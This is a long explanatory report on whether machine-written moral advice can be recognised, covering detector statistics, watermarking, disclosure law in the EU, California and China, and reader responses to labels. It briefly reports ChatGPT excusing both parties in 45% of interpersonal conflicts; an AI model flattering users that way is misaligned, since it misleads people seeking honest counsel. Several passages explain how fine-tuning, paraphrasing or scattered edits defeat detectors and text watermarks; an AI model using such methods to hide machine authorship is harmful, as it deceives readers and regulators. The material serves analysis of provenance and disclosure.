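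The prediction was based on the assumption that a more advanced model imitates people more closely. That is reasonable for a base model, but results from Lee and colleagues, and from Xu and Zubiaga on one of two tasks, suggest that preference tuning can move an assistant's prose away from ordinary human writing.

Nobody knows the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine-written moral advice. It depends on which people wrote the human advice, and would probably be lower for counsellors than for blunt forum commenters. It also depends on length. Cutting a text short can never increase TV, so an ideal detector cannot do better with the first two sentences of a reply than with the whole reply.

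Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough text. If δ is the TV for one sample, the number of independent samples that an ideal detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

Halving δ, the difference between human and machine writing, therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. Some finite number of sentences is enough as long as δ is above zero, but the formula leaves out a constant, so it can't be used to calculate that number.

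In one experiment, giving a simple classifier two samples from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Combining two independent scores would raise it to only about 0.81 under the bell-curve assumptions. The classifier trained on pairs may have been better for some other reason, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much a second sample helps in general.

The two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever text the detector receives, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that TV rises when it receives more. The bound matters more for the woman because she has only one reply. The sentences in that reply share a subject and an author, so they are not independent samples, and Chakraborty and colleagues' extension of the formula requires more text when samples depend on one another. Collecting many messages from the same account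 could help, but only if the same kind of author, human or machine, wrote them all.

### What a score means

To convert a detector's score into the probability that a machine wrote the text, the user needs the odds of machine authorship before seeing the score and a likelihood ratio measured on texts of the same kind and length. The score itself is not that probability. A Fast-DetectGPT score of 3 is not on a probability scale, and a classifier's score of 0.97 depends on the texts its developers chose for training.

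Which labels count as signs of AI can matter as much as which detector is used. GPTZero labels texts "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" and gives a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero labeled very few essays "AI" if they were submitted before ChatGPT existed. When the researchers also counted "Mixed" and less confident labels as signs of AI, the false positive rate rose about tenfold. A moderator who treats every label except "Human" as a sign of AI is therefore using a much less reliable test than the one behind the headline figures.

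A second detector may not settle a doubtful case. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors by running GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. Their results differed for 118 articles, 108 of which only Pangram had labelled as AI. Nobody knew who had written the articles, so the comparison cannot show which detector was right.

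Agreement between detectors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may respond to the same features. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), scores from both Pangram and GPTZero tended to rise with the share of academic vocabulary and of long words (correlations between 0.30 and 0.35). The texts tested included machine-edited ones, which may have contained more such words, so the correlations do not prove that the detectors penalise formal writers. If they do, both could mistake the same person's writing for a machine's.

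A detector can be right that a machine wrote a piece of advice without showing whose advice it is. Desai and colleagues distinguish who wrote a text's prose from who came up with its ideas. On texts with human ideas and machine prose, Fable 5.2 identified the prose as a machine's 81% of the time and the ideas as a person's 99% of the time. For example, a friend of the woman might decide that she must tell her mother and then ask an assistant to phrase the message kindly. A detector that flagged this message would be right about the wording, but the woman would be wrong to conclude that no person had thought about her problem.

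Institutions already act on such scores. According to Nakajima and Mizuno, a leading computer science conference used a commercial detector in 2026 to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) without review. Desai and colleagues report that in May 2026, people accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. *Granta*, which had published the story, investigated by asking Claude whether AI had written it. The accusation of misconduct was not upheld.

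If a detector flags the sympathetic reply about the brother, the woman can conclude that it resembles machine writing more closely than most of the human texts in the detector's tests did. If those texts were essays and news articles, she has learned little about whether a counsellor could have written the reply. She would have good reason to ask the adviser whether they had used AI, but not to accuse them of it.

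## When the marks disappear, and when people write with them

Most of the tests so far compare an assistant writing in its default style with a person writing alone. Advice on a real forum may fit neither description, because people can tell a model to use another voice, pick up its phrases in their own writing, or ask it to tidy their drafts.

### Asking for another voice

For 500 posts from the relationship forum, van Nuenen told the models to respond as a commenter there would. The gap between the models and the forum shrank by 48% for hedging and by 38% for advice to leave. If the gaps in the averages for the full set of posts shrank by the same percentages, the models' certainty ratio would rise from 0.21 to about 0.31, still below the forum's 0.42, and their leave ratio would rise from 0.30 to about 0.40, still below the forum's 0.58.

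That would make hedging a much weaker clue. Van Nuenen's hand check implied a difference in certainty of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a 48% cut would reduce that to about 0.4. A program that wrongly flagged 5% of human replies would then catch 11% of machine replies instead of 20%, so the likelihood ratio of a flag would fall from 4 to about 2.

The gap in permission to act widened by 77%. For the woman whose brother steals, "You don't have to keep his secret" would give her permission to act, while "You deserve honesty from your family" would only affirm her. When the models imitated the forum, they shifted further towards affirmation.

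Van Nuenen's explanation is that alignment training suppresses permission more persistently than it suppresses blunt wording. This is plausible because models can copy the vocabulary of the many forum threads they were trained on, but developers train them to be careful, in any voice, about telling a particular person what they may do. GPT-4.1-nano adopted a casual tone ("I totally get where you're coming from") but kept hedging. DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER", so at least one of the models could be as direct as the forum when asked.

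The 77% may exaggerate the difference between wording and stance. Van Nuenen's published list of permission phrases does not include direct orders, so "DUMP HER" would not count as permission. A model that copied the forum by giving more orders and adding "you deserve better" would appear to grant less permission, even though its advice had become more forceful. Better evidence of the difference is the earlier finding by Cheng, Yu and colleagues that instructions changed models' tone more easily than their moral verdicts.

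Models also change their style without being asked. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models moved towards their users' wording much more than people usually move towards each other's. So someone who asks about the brother in three curt sentences may get a less typical reply than someone who writes a long, careful message.

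### What readers notice after the disguise

Garcia and colleagues also asked 77 new participants to pick out text-davinci-002's answers after the rewriting mentioned earlier had matched them to the human answers in length and typing errors. Accuracy dropped below 60% but stayed clearly above chance. Even at 60%, if readers misjudged human and machine answers equally often, a verdict of "machine" would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. It would raise a 10% initial probability that a machine wrote the answer to 14%.

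Length no longer influenced the participants' guesses, but typing errors still did. This misled them, because the human and machine answers now had about equally many errors. Participants also still treated the first person as a sign of a human writer, which probably helped them, since the rewriting had not been designed to change pronouns. Cost-benefit words, which readers associate with AI, were also more common in the disguised answers than in the human ones. The rewriting had changed the style of the answers more than the kind of reasons they gave.

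Some people edit text to defeat detection software. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which simple edits made trained classifiers fail.

### Training a model on one writer's books

Further training can remove marks of machine writing that instructions alone do not. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same task, with the same 20 sample excerpts and description of each author's style. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the models' passages and none of the human ones, so the detailed instructions had not removed whatever it responds to.

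The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one passage. Pangram flagged one of the 30 passages (3%), and GPTZero flagged none. With so few passages, Pangram's true rate could be as high as 17%, which would still be a large drop from 97%.

The result fits the earlier evidence that Pangram and GPTZero respond mainly to the style that assistants acquire after base training. Further training on human prose can apparently replace that style, so a text that passes these detectors may come from a person or from a model with different training.

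The creative writers also judged the passages, without knowing which came from a model. They strongly preferred human passages to those from the prompted assistants, but slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones on quality. Among the prompted passages, they tended to dislike those with high detector scores, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. This suggests that the models had lost some of their stock phrases, although this kind of analysis cannot prove that clichés caused the dislike.

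Fine-tuning and generating text cost a median of $81 per author, and the amount of an author's writing made little difference to readers' preferences. An advice columnist's archive or a pastor's collected sermons might be enough to train a convincing imitation. But Chakrabarty and colleagues tested literary prose, and a model that copies a pastor's phrasing might still avoid telling someone what to do, as an assistant would.

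### Human writing that resembles a model's

A person's writing can come to resemble a model's if they let a model rewrite it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, they had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and compared how widely the scores varied before and after polishing.

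Rewriting reduced the variance of the scores by 21 to 50%, according to the paper's summary. The meaning changed little, as 87% of the similarity scores between original and rewrite, across all the rewritten texts, were above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 29%, so even the largest of these reductions left the texts noticeably different from one another. Some combinations of model and instruction fell outside the 21 to 50% range. When Gemini rephrased the Reddit stories, the variance fell by about 16%, which could be chance, and when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by about 23%.

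Sourati and colleagues also found that complexity became less varied in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts after the launch of ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker because the abstracts were already becoming more alike. On Reddit, a rise in machine-written text predicted a fall in variety up to 20 months later, but 83 months of data is very little for a test with such long delays.

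Writing that an assistant has polished can differ in style from the advice the assistant gives. Sourati and colleagues trained software to predict writers' traits from their text, then applied it to AI-polished versions. Its accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and it tended to classify the writers as older, more concerned with morality and less empathetic than they were. An assistant that comforts people when it gives advice may therefore make someone else's message seem colder when polishing it.

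Other researchers found little narrowing in published writing. Kosch and colleagues analysed 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Recent papers had a more varied vocabulary, and their sentence lengths varied as much as before. Four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper became about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025, then returned to their usual level in 2026. Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025) compared online news from 2018 and 2024 and found more words typical of language models in the 2024 articles, but little sign that vocabulary had narrowed.

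These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts differed from one another in complexity. Each text can use more varied words while all of them become more alike. A varied vocabulary may even be a sign of AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that the vocabulary of fully machine-written texts was about two standard deviations more varied than that of human texts. The vocabulary of the CHI papers could have become more varied because their authors used models, but Kosch and colleagues found that some of the change in word choice began before ChatGPT existed.

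If human advisers come to write as assistants do, even accurate observations about style become weaker evidence. For example, the likelihood ratio of 3.5 for validation came from rates of 76% for models and 22% for people. If the models stayed the same but a third of human replies came from people who offered validation as often as the models do, the overall human rate would rise to 40% and the ratio would fall to 1.9.

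### Picking up a model's vocabulary

Speech is better evidence than writing that people have picked up a model's words, because a writer may have pasted them in. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, which found that words ChatGPT overuses, including "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026) puts the growth in the spoken use of such words at roughly 25 to 50% a year.

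Some podcasters and academics read from scripts, which a model might have written. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) studied unscripted speech and found a more moderate rise in some AI-associated words but no significant rise in "delve". It could not establish that models caused the change, because that would require tracking individual speakers and how much machine text they encountered.

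People need not be unusually impressionable for this to happen. In the ChatGPT conversations, Blevins found that users adapted their language to the model about as much as people adapt to one another. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw Sourati and colleagues' research, says in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who do not use models start to write like them. The rewriting experiment cannot test that claim, because models made all the changes in it. The studies of speech count individual words, so they do not show whether people have started to hedge or comfort one another as assistants do.

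### Avoiding a machine-like style

In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI after it posted a tribute to the tennis player Jannik Sinner containing an em dash, according to *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026). The tribute also followed "This isn't just history" with what it was instead, another pattern that readers associate with AI. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) reports that writers are changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because polished prose can attract suspicion.

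Word counts alone cannot show how common this avoidance is. "Delve" began to decline in scientific abstracts after researchers identified it as a sign of ChatGPT in the spring of 2024, according to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025). In the CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" kept rising in the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23.

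Kosch and colleagues think the models changed rather than the writers, because only some of the suspicious words declined. But the same pattern could appear if writers deleted the notorious "delve" and overlooked "underscore". The timing doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, shortly after the words became well known. Both explanations could be partly right.

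Mezeklieva studied deliberate avoidance by asking participants to edit a news article so that it seemed more human and less like a simulated model's output, then pass it to the next participant. The simulated model also learned from earlier edits, so successful changes did not remain exclusively human. No chain of participants ran out of changes to make during the planned rounds. The articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, moving away from the varied vocabulary that Shan and colleagues found in machine text. Participants judged their own success, so the experiment shows that people can keep finding changes they believe make an article seem more human, but not whether readers or detectors would agree.

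Writers may also be avoiding outdated signs. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, puts GPT-6 Astra's rate of em dashes 88% below the rate in human writing before ChatGPT. If that holds for forum replies, a short reply by a person is about eight times as likely to contain an em dash as one by Astra. A human adviser who removes every dash would then look slightly more like Astra. Druck also reports that descriptions of what things are not appear 12 times as often in Astra's writing as in people's, so new habits can replace the old ones.

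### When a pastor and a model share the work

Suppose the woman also writes to her pastor, who drafts a reply: "Tell your mother this week. I'll come with you if you like." The pastor asks a model to polish it, and it returns: "It may be best to tell your mother this week, and I would be glad to come with you." As with the friend's message in the previous section, "machine-written" would describe the prose but not the judgement. The polish also made the advice less firm by changing "tell" to "it may be best to tell".

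In another case, the pastor asks a model for a draft, thinks about it and sends it unchanged. The model produced the recommendation and its wording, but the pastor decided to adopt the recommendation and can be asked to defend it. The woman receives the same words she would have if nobody had read the draft, so no detector can tell from the text alone whether the pastor thought about it.

| How the reply came about | Who chose the words | Who chose the recommendation | What style might show |
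|---|---|---|---|
| The pastor writes and a model corrects the grammar | Mostly the pastor | The pastor | That a model edited it |
| The pastor writes and a model rewrites | Mostly the model | The pastor | That a model worked on the prose |
| A model drafts and the pastor approves | The model | The model proposed it and the pastor adopted it | That a model wrote the prose |
| A model drafts and the pastor changes the recommendation | Mostly the model | The pastor | That a model wrote much of the prose |

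Shan and colleagues tested how well style distinguishes human writing from machine-written and machine-edited text. They used about 45,000 texts written entirely by a human or entirely by a model, and 273,420 human texts that models had edited. Fourteen simple measures of style distinguished human from machine-written texts with an AUROC of 0.97, but human from machine-edited texts with an AUROC of only 0.80. Edited texts stayed closer to their human originals than to texts that a model had written from scratch.

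The largest effect of editing was on the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, which fell by 3.1 standard deviations. Shan and colleagues got this figure by comparing each edited text with its own original and dividing by the spread of those changes. The earlier formula would turn it into an AUROC of about 0.99, but that formula applies to two separate groups of texts. Someone with both of the pastor's versions could easily notice the difference, but the woman has only the final one, and people's use of content words normally varies enough to hide much of the change.

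EditLens, software trained to recognise editing, did much better. It separated human from machine-edited texts with an AUROC of 0.97. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, it caught 91% of the edited ones, a likelihood ratio of about 18. It was weaker at telling edited texts from fully machine-written ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, while the simple measures reached 0.98 on that task. Using both might show that a model had polished the pastor's note rather than written it from scratch. But the test texts were encyclopedia articles, instructions, abstracts, factual answers and stories, and personal advice may be harder to classify.

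The experiment did not include people editing a machine's draft, which is what the pastor does in the last row of the table. *MixDetect* (2026) covers that case with a program that scores each word for AI editing. Its overall score falls when a person edits machine text, rises when a model edits further, and hardly changes when one person edits another's work. But a few new words can reverse the advice while changing the score only slightly, as when the pastor replaces the model's "talk to your brother first" with "tell your mother tonight".

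A model's draft can also influence the person who approves it. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they later reported. Kosch and colleagues also cite research in which people declared themselves authors of AI-generated text they did not feel they owned. The pastor could therefore sincerely tell the woman that the advice was their own, even if they would have recommended something else before reading the draft.

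## What disclosure rules require and how readers respond to disclosure

The woman can't tell from the prose of her pastor's note who worked out the advice, so she depends on someone telling her. Several governments now require source disclosure in some situations, which means telling readers that an AI system wrote a text. They place much of the duty on the companies that run the models, which know where a text came from without having to infer it from the style.

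### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*) has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply an AI system under their own name, called providers, must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark the text their systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must label that text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

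According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, amendments adopted in June 2026, shortly before the rules took effect, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That deadline has now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The exception for obvious cases is the part of EU law most relevant to whether style reveals a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list writing patterns among the factors that can make an interaction obviously artificial. But they limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience, and they add that knowing chatbots exist is not the same as recognising one. Garcia and colleagues'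 readers were right only 64 to 71% of the time, well short of that standard, so a company could not safely rely on its assistant's style as a reason to drop the notice.

Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions does not meet the notice requirement, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". One clear notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where users may be in distress or becoming attached to the system. If a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, the system has to tell them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

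### A chatbot, a columnist and a friend

If the woman types her question into a chatbot, the provider must tell her that it is AI no later than the start of the conversation. An automated account that answers her on the forum must also disclose that it is AI, and whom it is acting for. If her pastor reads a model's draft and sends it, no notice is due because she is dealing with the pastor. The European Commission warns that the possibility of a human stepping in does not remove the duty, so a system that answered the pastor's messages unsupervised would have to identify itself.

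A newspaper columnist who publishes the model's answer may have to label it if it concerns a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or justice. A quarrel over one family's bank account probably doesn't qualify, but a column about how families should pay for the care of elderly parents might. Even then, the columnist needs no label if an editor has examined the substance, checked the facts and had the power to reject the piece, and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. A spelling check does not count as review, and the exemption lapses if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies signing the EU's code of practice can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Readers of a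 carefully edited column may therefore never learn that a model wrote it.

A friend who forwards the model's answer has no duty to mention it. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and someone who only passes on a text is not responsible for how a model wrote it. The labelling rule also doesn't cover the pastor's note, because private correspondence is not published text, even when it is sent as part of someone's job.

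The provider must mark its output regardless of who uses it, except when the model only corrects grammar or does minor polishing. Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning needs a mark. The pastor's edited note doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the model added only a few words but made the advice less firm. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

### California and China

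California has several narrower laws. Its 2018 bot law, SB 1001, forbids using an automated account to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers to mark generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool, but it does not cover text, including written advice.

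China's measures on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, go further. Providers must put a visible label on or beside generated text and a hidden one in the metadata of generated files. People who publish such content online must declare that it is AI-generated. A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

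| Case | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot advises a user | Notice unless obvious, and a machine-readable mark | Notice from companion chatbots that could pass for human | Visible label |
| A columnist publishes machine advice | Label only if it concerns the public interest and lacks editorial review | No label under these laws | The person publishing it online must declare it |
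| A friend forwards it privately | No duty for the friend | No duty for the friend | Probably no duty, unless the friend publishes it online |

### Why the rules rely on marks instead of style

When a provider's system generates a text, the provider knows for certain that a machine wrote it. Anyone who later judges the text by its style can only estimate whether a machine wrote it, and that estimate changes when a company releases a new model or a user asks for another tone. If the law treated hedged, sympathetic prose as machine-written, a counsellor who writes that way would have to prove that they wrote their own advice, and the law would miss blunt text written by a model.

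China's measures contain a partial exception. If a platform finds no hidden label and no declaration from the user, but detects other traces of AI generation, it must tell readers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The measures do not define those traces, so a platform could use a detector that responds to style. If the detector mistook a person's own advice for AI output, the platform would attach a public warning to it, although the word "suspected" would convey some of the doubt.

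Companies can attach a mark to a file or build one into the words. A provenance record is an attached mark that stores information about the file's origin. The law firm Freshfields reports that the EU's code of practice requires these records to carry a digital signature and a time stamp. To sign a file, the company computes a short code from the file's contents and encrypts that code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the record came from the company and that nobody has altered the file since. But the record is lost when someone copies the model's answer into a message, because only the text is copied.

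### How a text watermark works

A watermark survives copying because it is a pattern in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple version in 2023. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), a program combines the previous token with a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half. It then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, which multiplies their odds by exp(δ). The division depends on the previous token, so "worry" might be green after "your" and red after "the".

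This is the same kind of exponential adjustment preference tuning makes, but it favours an arbitrary set of words instead of the ones raters like. Where green tokens would have had half the probability, a δ of 0.62 raises their share to 65%. A reader sees nothing unusual, because no particular word becomes more common throughout the text.

To check a text, someone with the key recreates the green list for each position and counts the green tokens. Text written without the key should contain about half. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test score is

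z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

A 200-token text with 130 green tokens scores 30/7.07, or about 4.2. A count that high would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

The main advantage of a watermark over a style detector is that its false positives shouldn't depend on how a person writes. A careful counsellor, a priest and a non-native speaker all choose words without knowing the key, so none of them should produce more green tokens than anyone else. The checker can calculate the false positive rate mathematically, without a sample of human advice, apart from complications such as repeated phrases, which it should count only once.

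The length of the text matters as much as it did for Hamilton's "upon". The table is for a watermark that raises the green share to 65% and a checker that flags scores of 4 or more, which would occur by chance in about one in 30,000 texts. The last column shows the results if editing removes the watermark from half of the tokens.

| Length of text | Average score | Caught if unedited | Caught after editing |
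|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tokens | 2.7 | 10% | Under 1% |
| 200 tokens | 4.2 | 59% | 3% |
| 400 tokens | 6.0 | 98% | 17% |

Each token helps determine the green list for the next one, so an editor who replaces a single word can spoil the test for both that word and the one after it. Changing a quarter of the words, scattered through the text, could therefore leave half of the tokens green only as often as chance predicts. Asking a second model to paraphrase the whole text would usually do more damage.

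A watermark also needs places where the model has several plausible next words. If one word has a 98% probability and is on the red list, a δ of 0.62 lowers that only to about 96%. Preference tuning may make this worse by concentrating probability on a few expected openings. A larger δ would strengthen the watermark but also push the model towards words that fit less well. Google's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, selects words differently, but short and predictable texts limit it too.

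These limits shaped the European code of practice. The code is voluntary, and its final version appeared in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens but not, as Freshfields notes, in shorter text. The assistant's reply about the brother is roughly 80 tokens long. The Act has no such threshold, so the provider would still have to mark the reply another way, such as with a provenance record.

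Checking may be difficult too. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says signatories must give the public a free way to check for their marks. But the law firm PLMJ reports that the code treats watermark detection in free-form text as less reliable and lets only specialists use it. With unlimited access, anyone could keep editing and retesting a text until the mark disappeared.

If the friend pastes the 80-token reply into a private message, the woman may receive no label, provenance record or watermark. If the provider had logged its outputs, it could compare her message with the log, which might identify even a short exact copy. But the code makes logging optional, and logging would require the company to keep material from people's private conversations. A user could also have run an openly available model without any watermark. The absence of a mark is therefore weak evidence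 that a person wrote the advice.

### What happens when readers see the source

The blind comparison in which GPT-4 imitated Appiah's style was a pilot study for a larger experiment by Meincke and colleagues. They used 20 dilemmas that appeared in *The Ethicist* after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. They recruited 187 people: 100 online participants, 69 business students and a panel of 18 clergy and academics.

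Participants who rated single answers found the two sources about equally useful. GPT-4 scored an average of 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When participants compared answers directly, the online group chose GPT-4's in 59.6% of cases and the expert panel in 55.5%, but the panel was far too small to establish a preference.

A second experiment, with 642 people, varied what they knew.

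| What participants saw | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|
| The dilemma, but no advice | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% suggests that reading good advice from a machine overcomes much of people's reluctance to accept it, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the question's wording may explain part of the drop. The first group said whom they would rather have advice from, while the others said which answer was more useful. Someone might find a machine's answer useful and still want to talk to a person.

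The last two groups can be compared more directly because both saw the same texts and answered the same question. Naming the sources shifted about seven choices in a hundred from ChatGPT to the human. The effect was real but modest, and nearly half of the choices still went to advice that participants knew came from ChatGPT.

The paper reports no question asking participants to identify the source of the advice, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence that people cannot recognise machine advice. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes it as a test of whether people could tell Appiah's advice from ChatGPT's. Two answers can be equally useful and still sound very different, so equal ratings don't show whether participants could tell them apart. Some participants in the unlabelled group may have recognised GPT-4's style and rated the advice lower because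 of it, in which case the true effect of knowing the source would be larger than seven points.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people were less willing to choose the machine after reading its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as whether to move unattended belongings on a beach. Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Four cases picked out afterwards are weak evidence, but they fit the complaint that a balanced answer can be unhelpful when someone wants a decision.

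### The same advice under two labels

Appiah and GPT-4 wrote different answers, and the label "human expert" might have attracted readers as much as the label "AI" put them off. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) removed the first problem by giving all participants the same piece of dating advice from ChatGPT. Half were told that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest were told that another online worker had.

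| Rating out of 7 | "ChatGPT" | "Online worker" | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5.30 | 5.85 | 0.45 |
| Quality | 5.41 | 5.74 | 0.30 |
| Authenticity | 5.02 | 5.78 | 0.59 |
| Would recommend following it | 5.32 | 5.72 | 0.33 |

The words were identical, so only the stated source can explain these gaps. The gap was largest for authenticity, perhaps partly because the request for advice contained the word "authentic", as the researchers point out. In an earlier part of the study, people wanted human advice most on relationships, so the penalty might be smaller for other subjects.

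Even when openly labelled, the ChatGPT advice scored slightly higher for both effectiveness and quality than advice from online workers. In another part of the study, people who did not know the sources gave the workers' advice average ratings of 5.23 and 4.98, respectively. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a label can reduce a good answer's advantage without making people prefer a worse one.

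Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) reported a more reassuring result from 3,308 Americans in *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*. Two of their experiments concerned personal goals, such as saving money or quitting smoking. Participants who learned that AI had written the advice considered its author less competent, but they rated the advice itself about as highly and were about as willing to follow it. The data could not rule out a small drop in willingness.

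According to the paper's description of the procedure, however, participants rated the content without knowing who wrote it, even in the groups that learned the author's identity. If so, the label could hardly have affected those ratings. Osborne and Bailey's experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when readers see the label first, at least for relationship advice.

In an experiment by Böhm and colleagues, about 500 people read an unlabelled answer on a public problem such as global warming, written by either a human expert or ChatGPT-3.5. They rated its author from 1 (definitely human) to 7 (definitely AI). The human answers averaged 3.32 and the machine's 3.27, so readers could not tell them apart and leaned slightly towards "human" for both. The model is old, the topics were not moral dilemmas, and the human answers came from experts, who may write more like an assistant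 than forum members do.

### Personal messages and the cost of honesty

A friend's message differs from a newspaper column because the recipient may take the effort of writing it as a sign of care. To test how AI affects that impression, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar showed AI-written messages, such as an apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. They told some participants nothing about the author and told others that a person had written the message, that AI had, or that it could be either.

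Molnar reports in *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that participants who knew AI had written a message tended to see the sender as lazy and insincere. Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the message judged the sender as favourably as if they had been told that a person wrote it. People who often used AI were no more suspicious.

Readers who could recognise the style of machine advice still have to think to look for it. Molnar's participants apparently did not, much like those in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment before they heard a chatbot was involved. But participants judging a stranger's apology in a study may be less alert than someone reading advice they are about to act on, and Molnar expects more suspicion in places such as universities.

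The result also gives senders a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The woman may think less of the friend if the friend says that ChatGPT wrote the message, but she will probably assume the words are the friend's own if the friend says nothing. The law does not correct this incentive because it does not cover private messages.

### Should readers know who is advising them?

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, said that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they read (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *European Commission published the final Code of Practice on marking and labelling*, 2026). But a label can make people reject advice that would have helped them. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations might let people consider the arguments before learning the source, though they recognise this could become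 manipulative. In the EU, a chatbot's provider could not do this unless the artificial source was already obvious, because users must be told no later than the first interaction.

The objection is strongest if readers discount the advice simply out of prejudice. Osborne and Bailey's participants read identical words, so the advice was equally good under either label, but readers cannot fully judge advice from its words. The woman might reasonably want to know whether her adviser has ever met her brother, will have to face her if the advice goes wrong, or would have told him he was right too. ChatGPT excused both parties in 45% of the conflicts that Klem and Peters submitted through its website. A reader who knows this has good reason to trust a reassuring reply less once she learns that ChatGPT wrote it.

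Labels also let people learn from experience. In Böhm and colleagues' last experiment, participants read one human and one AI answer to a public problem, rated both, and then chose an adviser for a different problem. Of those told which answer came from AI, 32% chose the AI adviser, compared with 23% of those who were not told. The increase came from participants who had preferred the AI's answer. Without labels, participants' opinions of the first answers made no difference to their choice. Hiding the source may therefore help readers accept a good piece of advice, but it may also keep them from learning which advisers to trust.

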